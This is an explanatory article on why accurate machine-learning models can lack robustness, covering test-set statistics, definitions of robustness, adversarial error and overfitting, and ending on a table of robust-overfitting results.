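# Robustness and accuracy in learned systems: why an accurate model can still fail

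## What a test score measures

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, might sort photographs or answer medical questions. Its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right on a given kind of data. Its robustness is how well it maintains a specified level of performance under specified disturbances, such as a move to a different hospital or an attacker altering its inputs. A model can be very accurate without being very robust.

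A test score can correctly measure something narrower than the skill its readers have in mind. Leading AI systems do well on medical questions, for example, but accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases by more than a third, when Bedi and colleagues altered the questions without changing the clinical reasoning behind them. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes their study, which appeared in JAMA Network Open in 2025.

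### Fitting and testing

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, begins with a simple problem of predicting from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam. The data are last year's homework averages and exam results. Every threshold between 0 and 100 gives a candidate rule, which predicts a pass above the threshold and a fail below it. The fitting program keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on last year's students.

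A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, follows the same principle but has far more adjustable numbers, millions or billions of them. No program can try every combination, so fitting starts with one and changes the numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the error on the examples.

The training set is the set of examples used to fit the model. The model's error on these examples is a poor guide to its error on new ones, because the model was chosen for its low error on the training set. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training example and looks up the answer. It makes no mistakes on the training set but can only guess on a new input.

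The usual way to estimate a model's error on new cases is to keep some examples, called the test set, out of training and score the model on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Seldin explains that it works because replacing a training example with a fresh one may change the model that training produces, while replacing a test example leaves the model unchanged. A test example therefore has the same status for the finished model as a future case, so the error on the test set equals, on average, the error on new cases.

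"New cases" here means new cases from the same distribution, which is the pattern of how often each kind of input and correct answer occurs. In the exam example, the distribution covers how many students average 70, how many average 30, and what share of each group passes. Nobody can write down the distribution for photographs or patients, and we only have samples from it.

Let x stand for an input, y for its correct answer and f for the model, so that f(x) is the model's answer. The true error is

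R(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y],

the probability that the model errs on a random case from the distribution. No one can observe this number directly. The test set gives an estimate of it, the share of mistakes among its n cases:

R̂(f) = (number of test cases where f(x) ≠ y) / n.

Accuracy is one minus the error. A model that makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test cases has an estimated error of 5% and a measured accuracy of 95%.

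### How precise the estimate is

Another 10,000 cases from the same distribution would have given a slightly different error rate. If the cases are independent, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about the square root of R̂(1 − R̂)/n. With an error of 0.05 and 10,000 cases, that is 0.22 percentage points. In about 95% of test sets, the measured rate is within 1.96 times that amount of the true rate, so the 95% confidence interval around a measured accuracy of 95% is about ±0.4 percentage points.

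In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. One network had scored 95.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.5% to 96.3%.

That calculation leans on an approximation that is good for large test sets and rough for small ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, needs no approximation and holds at every sample size and every true error. For a margin t,

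P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below α, the test needs at least n = ln(2/α) / (2t²) cases. For a margin of one point (t = 0.01) at 95% confidence (α = 0.05), n is about 18,400. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000, which is correct if the inequality bounds the deviation in only one direction.

| Test cases | 95% interval at a measured accuracy of 95% | Hoeffding margin, any model |
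|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points (rough) | ±13.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.43 points | ±1.4 points |
| 18,400 | ±0.31 points | ±1.0 point |
| 100,000 | ±0.14 points | ±0.43 points |

In both columns, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The true error is a fixed number, so the 95% refers to the randomness in which test set the evaluator draws. About one test set in twenty will give an interval that misses the true error, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether theirs is one of them.

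Neither result requires knowing how the model works. Once training is over, the model gets each test case either right or wrong, and the probability that it gets one wrong is R(f). Testing the model is then the same statistical problem as flipping a bent coin n times to estimate how often it lands heads.

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality confirms this. Score each of n independent test cases 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sum of the scores' deviations from the true error rate. The measured error rate exceeds the true one by at least t when S reaches nt. For any positive number λ, the chance of this is at most e^(−λnt) times the average value of e^(λS). Because the cases are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per case. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because each deviation averages zero and its two possible values are 1 apart. Setting λ = 4t gives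 the tightest bound, e^(−2nt²), and doubling it covers deviations in both directions. The proof doesn't depend on the number of parameters, the training method or the subject matter, so an evaluator can measure the accuracy of a model that nobody understands, provided someone can supply inputs with known answers.

Evaluators should state which kind of accuracy a score refers to. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because it must account for chance in which questions the test's makers included. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. NIST notes that evaluators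 often report one percentage without making clear which accuracy they mean. Anyone who uses a score as a forecast is relying on generalized accuracy, which the intervals above describe.

### What the precision rests on

These small margins hold when the test cases are independent draws, come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on, and were not used to train or choose the model. One cannot tell from the score alone whether these conditions hold. Gorriz (2026) notes more generally in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that accuracy is an average and does not by itself quantify the uncertainty around it.

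Test results are independent when the result on one case carries no information about the result on another. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 scans, 100 from each of 100 patients, and the model gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent results, and the interval at 95% accuracy is roughly ±4.3 points, not ±0.43. The score is far less certain than it looks, even if it is not biased up or down, and a model that passed comfortably may do badly on the next hundred patients. Seldin warns that with dependent data the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or may never reach it.

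Cross-validation is a common way to get more use out of a small data set. The analyst might split the data into ten parts and train ten models, each on nine parts, then test each model on the part left out. Any two of the models share eight parts of their training data. The ten scores are therefore not independent, as Gorriz stresses, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were can be too narrow.

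A test score estimates a model's accuracy on cases from the same distribution as the test set. When the cases in use come from a different distribution, the score does not measure accuracy in use, and a larger test set only makes the original estimate more precise. Under this distribution shift, the model can fail in situations that its training and test data did not represent. Attackers make the problem worse by deliberately choosing inputs that the model gets wrong. Spammers, for instance, rewrite their messages to get past the filter, so last year's spam is a poor sample of this year's.

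A test score is too high when the test set has influenced the training or choice of the model. The most obvious case is training on the test examples, which lets the model reproduce answers from its training data. A subtler case is using the test set to choose between models. Seldin describes an analyst who tests one model, dislikes the result, and switches to a neural network because it does better on the same test set. The network's score is biased because the test set helped to select it, whatever the analyst calls the data. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of particular examples and then does worse on new ones.

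When a score falls on new data, it takes some work to find out which condition gave way. Recht and colleagues built a second CIFAR-10 test set from the same source, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The network that had scored 95.9% now scored 89.7%. They split such a change into three parts, which can be written as

R̂_old − R̂_new = (R̂_old − R_old) + (R_old − R_new) + (R_new − R̂_new).

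The first bracket grows when researchers have tuned their models to the old test images. The second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is sampling luck. Luck could not account for a drop of 6.2 points, since the interval around the new score ran only from 88.3% to 91.0%. Tuning was also an unlikely explanation, because the later models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old images but lost less accuracy than the earlier ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions, even though the team had tried hard to keep them the same. The altered medical questions of 2025 changed the distribution more deliberately.

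### When an accurate score still misleads

Even when all three conditions hold, the score can be a bad guide, because accuracy weights all cases and all mistakes equally. If 1% of people have a disease, a classifier that outputs "healthy" for everyone is 99% accurate but finds none of the sick people. On 10,000 independent test cases, the interval around the 99% figure is about ±0.2 points, so the accuracy estimate is precise.

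Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 are sick. A classifier that labels everyone "healthy" makes 100 mistakes, so it is 99% accurate. Another classifier flags 90 of the sick people but also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 healthy ones. It makes 208 mistakes, which lowers its accuracy to 97.9%, but a clinic would prefer it because it detects most of the sick people.

Two other measures show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 90 of 288, or 31%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, compared with none for the classifier that always outputs "healthy".

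Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the task. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Precision matters more for a filter that selects videos for children, because including a harmful video is worse than leaving out a harmless one. Recall can matter more for a shoplifting detector, since a shop may accept false alerts in order to catch most thieves.

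Sometimes the cost of each kind of error can be written down. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, the house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire is 1,500 times as expensive as a false alarm, so the owner does best to call whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. Maximizing accuracy would mean calling only when a fire was more likely than not.

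Rare cases are often the ones a system is meant to catch. *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a 2025 Virginia Tech study that tested machine-learning models that predict deaths in hospital. The models failed to recognise 66% of the cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other indicators of severe decline. If such patients are few, an average over all patients can hide this failure.

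Rarity also makes these failures harder to measure. In the disease example, the test set has 10,000 people, but recall is calculated from only the 100 who are sick. The 95% confidence interval around a recall of 90% is therefore about ±6 points, compared with about ±0.3 points for the same classifier's accuracy.

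## What it means for a system to be robust

A claim about robustness has to specify a model and a kind of data, as a claim about accuracy does, but also the disturbances and how much performance may fall. The best-known official definitions of robustness don't specify the disturbances or the acceptable fall in performance.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness, in a joint report on neural networks, as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). The report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but a note allows the definition to cover hardware failure. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, uses "under a variety of circumstances" instead. NIST also extends robustness to unanticipated uses, where the system should at least keep potential harm to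 people low. A 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, reproduced in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, specifies the disturbances as invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions.

### Why no system can meet the ISO wording

No system can meet a definition of robustness that covers "any circumstances", because that includes a power cut. The definition still fails if it is limited to input data. If a scanner fault turns every image black, for example, a sick patient and a healthy patient produce the same image, so a model that gives one answer per image is wrong about one of them. If the model answers "healthy" for a black image and every patient that day is sick, its accuracy is zero, even if it never errs on a normal scan.

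A model that is wrong on 5% of cases would have an accuracy of zero if it were tested only on those cases.

NIST's wording has the opposite weakness. Two kinds of lighting are already "a variety of circumstances", so almost any system could pass.

In practice, ISO and IEC do not apply the definition literally. Their 2021 report describes the evaluation of robustness as case-specific, and ISO/IEC (2023) refers to performance "under varying conditions". A draft standard from December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025), repeats "any circumstances" but requires an organisation to document where it intends to use the system, which disturbances it will test and what threshold the system must meet. An evaluator could check a system against that document, which would not be possible with the definition.

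### Robustness of what, and to what

Freiesleben and Grote proposed a definition of robustness in 2023. As Tamponi and colleagues summarise it, robustness is a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target is what should stay stable, such as accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the source of the images. The domain is the range of changes considered, and the tolerance is how far the target may move.

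A claim about an X-ray model might then read: accuracy moves by no more than two points when the images come from any of five named scanners. If T is the original accuracy, T_m the accuracy with scanner m, and α the tolerance, the claim is

|T_m − T| ≤ α for every m in the domain.

If the model breaks the limit on even one scanner, the robustness claim is false, however rarely hospitals use that scanner. The same model may satisfy the claim for five scanners but fail when a sixth is added, or satisfy it with a limit of two points but fail with a limit of one.

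Tamponi and colleagues say an evaluator should answer two questions before testing: robustness of what, and robustness to what? They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer model against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The answer to the first question is therefore the same in both studies, but the answers to the second are unrelated. A good result in the first study would not be evidence that the kidney-cancer model works in another country.

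The ISO/IEC draft further divides the second question by whether the disturbance falls within the system's intended use. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, a cheap microphone or background conversation falls within the intended use, while Austrian German falls outside it. The maker can still test the system on Austrian speakers without committing to serve them, so that users know what to expect if they try it.

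### Three formulas

Given these choices, researchers measure robustness in three main ways. Let D be the distribution the original test set was drawn from. As before, f is the model, x is the input and y is the correct answer.

The simplest way is to pick one other distribution, Q, and measure the error there:

R_Q(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

This is an average over the cases in Q. Subtracting the original error R_D(f) gives the drop in performance, which is one of the measures in the ISO/IEC draft. Q need not contain any new kinds of cases. For example, if a speech recogniser gets 8% of men's sentences and 4% of women's sentences wrong, its error is 6% when half the speakers are men and 7.2% when 80% are. The result describes only Q, so good performance at a second hospital does not show that the system will perform well at a third.

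An evaluator who cares about several distributions can collect them in a family G and report the largest error:

max over Q in G of R_Q(f).

If a model's error is 4%, 6% and 15% at three hospitals, this measure is 15%. It takes the worst case across hospitals but averages over the patients within each one, so it can hide a group of patients for whom the model performs badly. Adding mixtures of the three hospitals' patients to G does not change the measure, because the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the three errors and cannot exceed the largest. Adding every possible distribution would raise the measure to 100% for any model that ever errs, which is the same problem that "any circumstances" raises.

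With the remaining formula, the disturbance can differ from case to case. Let δ be a perturbation, meaning a change to an input, and let Δ be the set of permitted perturbations. The expected worst-case error is

E[max over δ in Δ of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y}].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases from D. Each case scores 1 if any permitted perturbation makes the model err, and the formula averages these scores. The result is a worst case over perturbations and an average over cases. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls it the robust error. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, as long as Δ includes making no change.

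The maximum error over the edits in Δ can be much higher than the average. Suppose that Δ contains 100 edits and that, for each image, exactly one of them fools the model. An edit picked at random causes an error 1% of the time, yet the expected worst-case error is 100%. The average matters for sensor noise, while the worst case matters when an attacker can find the edit that works.

Other measures fall in between. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring the right answer under most perturbations instead of all of them, because training against the worst case can be too conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy. If "most" means at least 95 of the 100 edits, the error in the example falls from 100% to zero. This measure would suit a camera in bad weather, but it would be a poor guide to a camera that somebody wants to fool.

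### Stability is not correctness

Robustness is appealing partly because a correct answer can be lucky. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) recalls Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock, which shows the right time to someone who happens to look at the right moment but would have misled them a minute earlier. A correct classification that would change after a trivial edit is similar. One might therefore define robustness as stability, which the ISO/IEC draft defines as producing "invariant output" under specified perturbations.

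Stability is also easy to test because nobody has to supply the correct answers. An evaluator can swap neighbouring letters in a sentence, or add a random web address to a post, and check whether the model's answer changes.

A model that labels every scan "healthy" is perfectly stable but useless. Stability also causes errors when an edit changes the correct answer. If someone edits a healthy scan so that it shows a tumour, a model that still answers "healthy" is wrong.

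Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the research literature. Depending on the definition, the researcher compares the model's answer to the edited input, f(x′), with the model's answer to the original input, the correct answer to the original, or the correct answer to the edited input. The table applies each definition to the two problems above.

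| Compare f(x′) with | Sick patient, harmless edit, model always answers "healthy" | Edit adds a tumour, model switches to "tumour" | Edit adds a tumour, model still answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's original answer | no failure | failure | no failure |
| the original correct answer | failure | failure | no failure |
| the new correct answer | failure | no failure | failure |

Only the last row gives the sensible verdict in every case. Researchers often settle for one of the others because they usually have no correct answers for the edited inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. The expected worst-case error above follows the middle row, since y is the correct answer for the original input.

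Diochnos and colleagues also show when the choice of definition makes no difference. The second and third definitions agree if no permitted edit changes the correct answer, and all three agree if the model was also right about every original input. The formula for worst-case error is therefore sound only when Δ excludes edits that change the correct answer, such as the added tumour.

Researchers usually try to achieve this by keeping the edits small, but a small edit can still change the correct answer. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels of an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then examined a model with a certificate, a proof that no permitted perturbation changes its answer on a given input. The model was certified on 87% of the test images for changes of up to 0.4 in the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The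 team made edits within that limit that were meant to change the digit, and asked people what they saw. The model agreed with the people on 60% of the images edited by a program and on only 12% of those edited by hand. The proof was valid, but the model's answers stayed fixed even on many images where the edit had changed the digit.

This problem comes from using pixel distance to decide which edits are harmless, so a better model would not solve it. If the limit on distance is small, the model may still fail on larger edits that change nothing important, and if the limit is large, some permitted edits change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always puts inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers is as hard as the original task. Anyone who had such a measure could classify new inputs perfectly by copying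 the answer of the nearest labelled example.

Hornischer proved a further limit on stability. Suppose a model must give the same answer to any two realistic images within a fixed distance ε of each other. If a picture of a 1 can be turned into a 7 through a chain of realistic images, in steps smaller than ε, the answer must stay the same at every step, so a model that labels the 1 correctly will also label the 7 as a 1. When such chains connect all the realistic images, the model must give them all the same answer. A useful model can meet this requirement only if the classes are separated by gaps that no such chain can cross.

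One way to loosen the rule is to let each image have its own safe distance, however small. Hornischer objects that this version is too easy to satisfy. A network that answers "stop sign" whenever a continuous score exceeds 0.9 would give that answer robustly in this sense, however badly it was trained. Hornischer thinks a more promising start is to require the same answer on most nearby images, as Robey and colleagues propose. The expected worst-case error avoids the problem in a different way. It measures the share of cases that fail, so it allows some failures near the boundary between a 1 and a 7 without contradiction.

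Some researchers reject accuracy as a measure of robustness. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that this use of accuracy has no theoretical justification and proposes a measure based on posterior agreement, a theory of model validation. Any replacement would still have to give a low score to the model that always answers "healthy". Robust accuracy can fail to do this, because when few patients are sick and the permitted edits are harmless, the model's robust accuracy is as misleadingly high as its clean accuracy. Its recall is zero with or without edits, so the choice of which property to test for robustness matters here as much as the choice of formula.

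### A fragile model against a sturdy one

Suppose one classifier has a clean accuracy of 99% and a robust accuracy of 19%, while another has 95% on both. The second is more robust, but it isn't better for every use. A later section derives this contrast in accuracy from a theorem.

If an attacker applies the worst permitted edit to a share q of the inputs, chosen at random, the fragile model's overall accuracy is

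0.99(1 − q) + 0.19q = 0.99 − 0.80q.

The sturdy model's accuracy is 0.95 whatever q is. The two models are equally accurate at q = 0.05, so the fragile model makes fewer mistakes as long as attackers tamper with less than 5% of the inputs. When sorting a museum's own photographs, which nobody has a reason to tamper with, the fragile model makes one mistake in a hundred instead of five.

The robust model becomes the better choice at lower rates of attack when mistakes under attack do more harm. If each does k times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the two models do equal harm on average when q/(1 − q) = 1/(19k), where q is the share of inputs attacked. With k = 100, the robust model is better once attackers reach about one input in 1,900. A malware filter could easily be in that position, since the attacked inputs are the ones it exists to catch.

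Neither model would stop a persistent attacker who needs only one success. If the attacker tries ten unrelated inputs against the sturdy model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has a perturbation that works (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Against the fragile model, the chance is 96% with two inputs.

The drop in performance alone is a poor way to choose between models. A model with 60% accuracy both with and without an attack has no drop, and neither does a model with 95% accuracy in both conditions. The 60% model also has a smaller drop than one that goes from 99% to 90%, though it is less accurate in both conditions. A robustness claim should therefore include the performance that remains under attack as well as the amount lost.

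### How robustness differs from related properties

Security means preventing unauthorised access and use, including theft of a model or its training data. It overlaps with robustness when attackers supply malicious inputs, but *Robustness*, by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, does not count unauthorised access that compromises privacy as a robustness issue.

Under the definition NIST uses, a system is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A system that breaks down every week in normal use is unreliable even if nothing has disturbed it. The boundary between reliability and robustness is not settled, however, since ISO/IEC classes robustness as one part of reliability.

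A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A disturbance can lower the model's accuracy without harming its calibration if its confidence falls to match.

Generalization means doing well on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. NIST uses "generalizability" as another name for robustness, and *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalizes if and only if it is "weakly robust". In that theorem, though, robustness concerns how closely a model's errors on training examples match its errors on test examples from the same distribution. An overfitted model can fail on new cases even when nobody has altered its inputs and the distribution has not changed.

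## How overfitting produces errors on new data

Every training example mixes a pattern that will recur in new cases with accidents that will not. In the homework data, the pattern is that students with high averages tend to pass. The accidents include a strong student having flu on exam day and a clerk typing "fail" instead of "pass". During fitting, matching a typing mistake lowers the training error as much as matching a typical result.

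A simple rule cannot match most of the chance accidents in the training data. Moving a single threshold far enough to cover one unlucky student would misclassify many ordinary ones. A flexible model, however, can change its answer for that student and hardly anyone else. Training tends to pick up the broad pattern first, because this removes many errors at once, and then fits the accidents one by one. These later changes improve the training score but make some predictions about new students worse.

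A model can overfit even when every label is correct. Suppose an analyst has pass-or-fail exam results for ten students, along with 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each student, all as random as coin flips. Each fact has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten results, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. A rule based on such a fact would be 100% accurate on these ten students but no better than a coin flip on the next ten.

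The usual measure of overfitting is the generalization gap:

gap = accuracy on the training data − accuracy on new data from the same distribution.

A small gap does not make a model good. Guessing by coin flip has an average gap of zero.

### A nearest-neighbour example

Suppose students pass if their homework average, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5 and fail otherwise, but a clerk has recorded a random 10% of the results wrongly. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every record. To predict a new student's result, it finds the record with the closest homework average and copies its result.

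This classifier scores 100% on its training data because each stored student's nearest neighbour is that same student. For a new student, it copies the nearest stored record, which is wrong 10% of the time, so it is 90% accurate against the true results, except for a few students very close to 0.5. A simple threshold at 0.5 matches only 90% of the training records but classifies every new student correctly.

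If the same clerk records the new results, the classifier's prediction matches the record when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. New data from the same distribution include the clerk's mistakes, so the classifier's generalization gap is 18 points.

| Classifier | Training records | New students, true results | New students, clerk's records | Gap |
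|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 90% | 82% | 18 points |
| Majority of the three nearest | 91% | 97.2% | 87.8% | 3.2 points |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 0 |

The classifier with the best training score is the least accurate on new students. A vote among three neighbours helps because the records on either side usually outvote an isolated wrong one.

### Pockets of error

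The same example shows how overfitting affects robustness. Suppose the training data contains n students whose averages are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each wrong record creates a pocket of error about 1/n wide, covering the points closer to that record than to any other. There are about n/10 pockets, so they cover a tenth of the line and accuracy is 90% whatever n is.

The distance to the nearest wrong record depends on n. From a random point on the line, the next wrong record in each direction is on average about 10/n away, and the nearer of the two is about 5/n away. That is 0.005 with 1,000 students and 0.0005 with 10,000. With ten times as much data, accuracy stays at 90%, but the change needed to cause an error is ten times smaller.

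The largest permitted change, ε, is set here at 0.005. A change of up to ε in either direction can reach about 2εn + 1 neighbouring records, and the classifier withstands every permitted change only if all of them are right. The probability of this, which is the robust accuracy, is 0.9^(2εn+1).

| Training students | Accuracy on new students | Average distance to a wrong record | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.005 |
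|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.005 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.002% |

Accuracy depends on how much of the line the pockets cover, and robustness depends on the distance to the nearest pocket. Measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish the three classifiers. Voting among a fixed number of neighbours makes the pockets rarer, but they still get closer together as n grows. They disappear only if the number of neighbours also grows with n.

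### Why very large models can fit everything

In the traditional account of overfitting, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The error first falls because the model captures more of the pattern, then rises because the model also fits the noise. The textbook advice is therefore to stop adding parameters at the bottom of the U.

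If a model already fits every training example, making it larger may cause its error on new data to fall a second time, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. Researchers call this double descent.

Linear regression is simple enough to show the effect in numbers. Take n = 100 training examples with p features each, where the features are independent draws from a bell curve. Among the coefficients that fit the examples best, choose the smallest ones, measured by their sum of squares. If the noise in the training answers has variance σ², the extra squared error it causes on new cases is, on average,

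σ² · p / (n − p − 1) when p < n − 1, and

σ² · n / (p − n − 1) when p > n + 1.

| Features (p) | Error caused by noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The error peaks when there are about as many features as examples. There, only one set of coefficients fits all the data, and the coefficients usually have to be very large to match the noise in every example. With 1,000 features, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and the set with the smallest coefficients overall spreads the noise thinly across all the features. Gradual training that starts from zero reaches this set even without a penalty on large coefficients. A training method's tendency to favor some solutions over others is called its inductive bias, and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes double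 descent to it.

Small coefficients weaken the model's response to the real pattern as well as to the noise. If all 1,000 features matter equally, the fitted model recovers only about a tenth of the signal. Fitting the noise adds little error on new data when a few strong features account for the pattern and the model fits the noise with many weak ones.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a model that fits its training data perfectly. Overfitting is benign if the model is still right almost everywhere, tempered if it is roughly right but clearly worse because it fitted the noise, and catastrophic if its predictions are wrong everywhere, as at the peak of double descent. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a tempered case, since it scores 10 points lower than the simple threshold.

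Neural networks are harder to analyse than linear regression. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places many practical cases of overfitting between benign and harmful, though much closer to benign, and describes the general conditions for each as an unsolved problem. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces benign overfitting and double descent in simple linear models and argues that neither requires a new theory of generalization. On this view, a model that can represent very complicated functions can still do well on new data, as long as training favours simpler functions that fit the training data equally well.

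Fitting every example can also help when the odd-looking examples are correct. For example, a photograph collection may have one picture of an unusual cat breed in the training set and another in the test set. A model that fits the first picture is more likely to get the second one right. During training, though, a rare but correct example looks much like a mislabelled one, so a model that fits one kind will often fit the other.

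### Benign for accuracy, harmful for robustness

A large model may confine its errors to regions so small that they barely affect accuracy. But Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that, with enough data, any model that fits wrong labels is not robust.

The argument works by covering the inputs with small regions. Suppose K balls of radius r together contain a share c of all inputs, each ball has a probability of at least c/K, and all the inputs within a ball have the same correct answer. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples n satisfies

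n ≥ (K / (ηc)) · ln(K/α),

then with probability at least 1 − α, every model that fits all the training labels has an error within distance 2r of at least a share c of inputs.

The chance that a particular ball receives no mislabelled example is at most (1 − ηc/K)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ηcn/K) and so at most α/K. Summing over the K balls gives a chance of at most α that at least one receives none. If every ball contains a mislabelled example, then every input in a ball is within 2r of a point where the model gives the wrong answer because it has fitted the wrong label.

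In the homework example, dividing the line into 100 intervals of width 0.01 gives r = 0.005 and c = 1. With 10% wrong labels and α = 0.05, the condition is n ≥ 7,601. With at least that many students at random points on the line, there is at least a 95% chance that every new student is within 0.01 of an error. The guarantee covers both neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Sanyal and colleagues then tested the mechanism by taking one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST, adding random noise to them to make 4,000 training images, and flipping some of the labels. When the noise was slight, the images of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. When the noise was strong, the network used it to tell the mislabelled images apart and fitted them all. Its ordinary test error then stayed near zero for a range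 of label-error rates, while its error under attack jumped. On the full MNIST data, error under attack also rose much faster than ordinary error as the team added wrong labels.

Two results support this explanation. In the network's internal representation of the images, most successful attacks clustered around mislabelled training images. Attacks also succeeded far less often after 20 training steps, when the network had learned only the correctly labelled images, than after 160 steps, when it had also fitted the mislabelled ones.

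Wrong labels only partly explain why models are fragile. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks are much more vulnerable than they would be from fitting wrong labels alone, and that removing those labels does not make a network robust. They suggest that standard training also produces simpler boundaries between classes than robustness requires.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a similar guarantee without requiring each ball to contain a single class. They also showed that the guarantee explains little about images. On a line, ten times as much data brings the nearest wrong label ten times closer. If the data fill a space of d dimensions, the distance shrinks only by a factor of 10^(1/d), or about 0.3% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. By their rough calculation, more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images would be needed for the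 theorem to explain an effect that appears in experiments with 50,000.

Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which a model can fit exponentially many examples, including mislabelled ones, and remain robust on almost all inputs. Fitting wrong labels therefore does not always make a model fragile, so the damage in real networks must depend on the data or on which of the many possible fits training produces. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes also harmed robustness less than random mistakes at the same rate, so studies that flip labels at random probably overstate the harm from human mistakes.

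*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that a model can fit noise in its training data with little loss of ordinary accuracy and still have a very large error under adversarial attack, even when the true function it approximates is robust.

### Robust overfitting

An obvious remedy is adversarial training, which alters each training input to raise the model's error and then fits the model to the altered version. This method, whose drawbacks a later section covers, leads to its own form of overfitting.

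In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. Further training kept improving robust accuracy on the training images but lowered it to 48.6% on the test images. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried.

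| Image collection | Permitted change per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

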